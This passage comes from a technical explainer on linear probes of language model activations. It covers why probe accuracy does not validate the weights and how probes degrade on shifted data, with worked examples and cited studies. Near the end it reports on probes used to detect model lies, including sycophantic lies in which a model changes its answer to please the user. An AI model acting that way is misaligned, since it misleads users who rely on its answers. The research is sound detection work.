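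Accuracy was lower within a single category of conflict, which also suggests that the pooled accuracy depends on telling conflicts apart. When Balp-Straffon and colleagues trained and tested probes within one category, balanced accuracy averaged 0.68 for Qwen and 0.65 for gpt-oss. It fell to 0.50 and 0.56 when they tested on other categories. The single-category probes presumably had less training data than the pooled ones, which could account for part of the difference between them.

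### Why high accuracy does not validate the weights

All of these scores depend on w only through the probe's outputs. If two coordinates are always equal, the weight vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1) give the same outputs and get the same scores, even though they are perpendicular. In a related result, *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) proves that the vector that represents a feature and the vector that reads it can be almost perpendicular, unless both have lengths close to 1.

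Balp-Straffon and colleagues compared their best direction with the difference of means and with the weights of a logistic probe. Across layers, the average absolute cosine was 0.02 between the best direction and the difference of means, 0.07 between the difference of means and the logistic weights, and 0.30 between the best direction and the logistic weights. The difference of means was clearly the worst classifier, with a highest accuracy of 0.81, compared with 0.97 for the best direction and 0.92 for the logistic probe, although they describe the three as equivalent classifiers. The low cosine between the two more accurate probes is more surprising, because their directions would be parallel if the classes were normal with the same covariance and data were unlimited.

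The most accurate direction also did little to steer the model. Adding it to the activations raised the share of coherent responses that followed the system prompt from 13% to 16%. Adding the average of four logistic directions, each fitted to a different conflict, raised the share to 53%.

The same method can also give different weights when the data is split differently. *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (2026) trained probes on a maze-solving network with five different splits of the puzzles. Several of the probes had accuracies between 78% and 85%, but their directions varied across the splits.

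A correlated property can influence the weights even if the probe doesn't need it. *Probing Classifiers Are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (Kumar, Tan and Sharma, 2022) proves this for maximum-margin classifiers, which logistic regression approaches on separable data. Suppose the first coordinate encodes the property and the second encodes something else. The positives are at (1, 1) and (3, −1), and the negatives are at (−1, −1) and (−3, 1). The first coordinate alone classifies every example correctly, and the second has the same average in both classes. But the maximum-margin direction is (1, 1), which weights both coordinates equally.

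For the examples nearest the boundary, the second coordinate happens to agree with the label, so using it increases their distance from the boundary from 1 to 1.41. The examples farther out move closer but are still classified correctly. Accuracy is 100% with or without the second coordinate, so it can't show that the probe uses that coordinate. However, the probe misclassifies a new positive example at (1, −2).

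This makes it risky to erase a property by repeatedly projecting out a probe's weights. In experiments by Kumar and colleagues, the projections removed more information about the classifier's task when the property was more strongly correlated with that task, and eventually the classifier could only guess.

### Probes on shifted data

Held-out examples from the same dataset usually contain the same accidental correlations as the training data. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) therefore prioritizes performance on other datasets. It cites Levinstein and Herrmann (2025), who found that truth probes fail on something as basic as negation.

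How much accuracy a probe loses on new data depends on how that data differs from its training data. In *Multilingual Embedding Probes Fail to Generalize Across Learner Corpora* (2026), probes for language proficiency did 37.9% worse on texts from other sources, apparently because they had relied on the texts' language and topic. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) reports that probes perform poorly on long texts and multi-turn conversations. By contrast, in *Legible Failures* (2026), a probe for mix-ups between items in a prompt still outperformed the models' own confidence when the vocabulary, the filler text or the amount of interference changed.

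A lower score on new data can have several causes:

- The new examples may be harder, so that even a probe trained on them would do badly.
- m(h) may be the same curve, with the new activations on a different part of it, so that the best linear approximation changes.
- m(h) itself may be different.

In the example y = h², only the best linear approximation changes. On prompts where h has mean 1, the best line is 2h. On prompts where h has mean 3, this line has an R² of 0.11, compared with 0.95 for a refitted line. The original line's predictions are too low by 4 on average and don't rise steeply enough. But they still rise with h, so their correlation with the target is the same as the refitted line's. A ranking measure wouldn't detect this shift, though a fixed cutoff would stop working. With several coordinates, the best direction can also rotate, and then the ranking gets worse too.

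m(h) can change even if the class means stay where they are. In the two-coordinate example with δ = (2, 0), the coordinates have a correlation of 0.8 within each class, and Fisher's discriminant, (1, −0.8), is 95% accurate. If the correlation is −0.8 in another dataset, subtracting the second coordinate adds noise instead of cancelling it, and accuracy falls to 72%. The correct direction is now (1, 0.8), so the same activation has a different probability of being positive. The difference of means is 84% accurate on both datasets.

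This may explain a finding in *How well do truth probes generalise?*, an older study of Llama-2-13B-chat with 18 datasets. Discriminant probes outperformed the difference of means on the dataset they were trained on but did worse on the others. Mishra and colleagues likewise found that the difference of means outperformed logistic regression on clinical notes, the writing style least like the training text. They attribute this to the logistic probe's ridge penalty, which seems unlikely because a stronger penalty moves the weights towards the difference of means. The logistic probe may instead have learned to cancel noise in a way that works only for textbook prose.

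Their study separates several kinds of shift. They took 500 questions from MedQA, a set of American medical exam questions, each with a correct and a wrong answer. They had a language model rewrite these as textbook prose, patients' questions, clinical notes and casual messages, then trained probes on the textbook versions, using four models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. To test the effect of subject matter, they also trained probes on some medical specialties and tested them on others.

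| Change from the training data | Average loss of AUROC |
|---|---|
| Other medical specialties | 0.03 |
| Other writing styles | 0.10 |
| Medical questions from MMLU, a general exam benchmark | 0.12 |
| MedMCQA, questions from Indian entrance exams | 0.21 |

A probe trained on all four styles recovered about 0.06 of the 0.10 lost to writing style and lost at most 0.03 on textbook prose. A single linear function can therefore work fairly well on all four styles, and much of the original loss came from training on only one style.

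On MedMCQA, AUROC was between 0.52 and 0.60, close to chance. Rewriting a sample of the questions in the MedQA format made no difference. By elimination, Mishra and colleagues suspect the way the exam writers wrote the wrong answers, though they didn't test this directly. The wrong answers may be harder for small models to recognise, in which case the truth direction may not have changed. A probe trained on MedMCQA also did poorly on MedQA (0.61), but this doesn't show that the direction changed, since a probe trained where the signal is weak would do poorly anywhere.

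A researcher can check whether the new data are harder by training a probe on them. If that probe does well, the researcher can fit one linear probe to both datasets. Good scores on both would mean that the original probe failed because its training data weren't varied enough. If the joint probe fails, comparing flexible probes trained with and without a marker for the dataset can help show whether m(h) has changed.

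In *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness*, Stacey, Orgad and colleagues (2026) trained over 2,000 probes to predict whether a model's answers were reliable. They scored how well each probe ranked the answers, with 1 for a perfect ranking and 0 for chance. For short answers by Llama-3.1-8B, a small neural network on middle-layer activations scored 0.63 when its training and test data came from the same dataset, 0.46 when it was trained on a mixture of other datasets, and 0.32 when it was trained on a single dataset from a different task. The probability that Llama assigned to its own answer scored 0.57 without any training.

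Linear probes trained and tested on each dataset separately still did well, so the new data weren't simply harder. Stacey and colleagues infer that the relation between activations and correctness appears to change. The best linear approximation clearly changes, but this could happen even with a single fixed, curved m(h) if the datasets sample different regions of it. The neural network's failure doesn't settle whether m(h) changed either, because a flexible probe can't learn the shape of m(h) where it has no training examples.

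Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, also trained probes on several datasets at once. In Llama-3.3-70B, probes for five kinds of truth, including empirical, logical and ethical truth, worked well on one another's data. These probes almost completely failed to detect sycophantic lies, in which the model changes its answer to please the user (AUROC about 0.55). In another dataset, the prompt told the model to pretend to be dishonest, so true statements counted as lies. A probe trained on this dataset had an AUROC of 0.28 on ordinary statements, so it mostly ranked them backwards. These labels changed m(h), because the same "truth" coordinate now went with the opposite label.

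The cosine between two probes' weights was a mediocre predictor of how well one would work on the other's data, with an R² of 0.56 across pairs of datasets. The correlation between their outputs on the test data predicted it almost perfectly, with an R² of 0.98. We would expect this because AUROC depends only on a probe's outputs, and the probe trained on the test dataset was nearly perfect there.

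A single linear probe trained on all the datasets did well on each, including the sycophantic lies. Poor transfer between two datasets therefore doesn't rule out a linear function that works on both. But the joint probe may have added up separate directions for different kinds of lie, much as a latitude probe could add up directions for countries. A researcher could test this by leaving out each kind of lie in turn and checking whether a probe trained on the others detects it.
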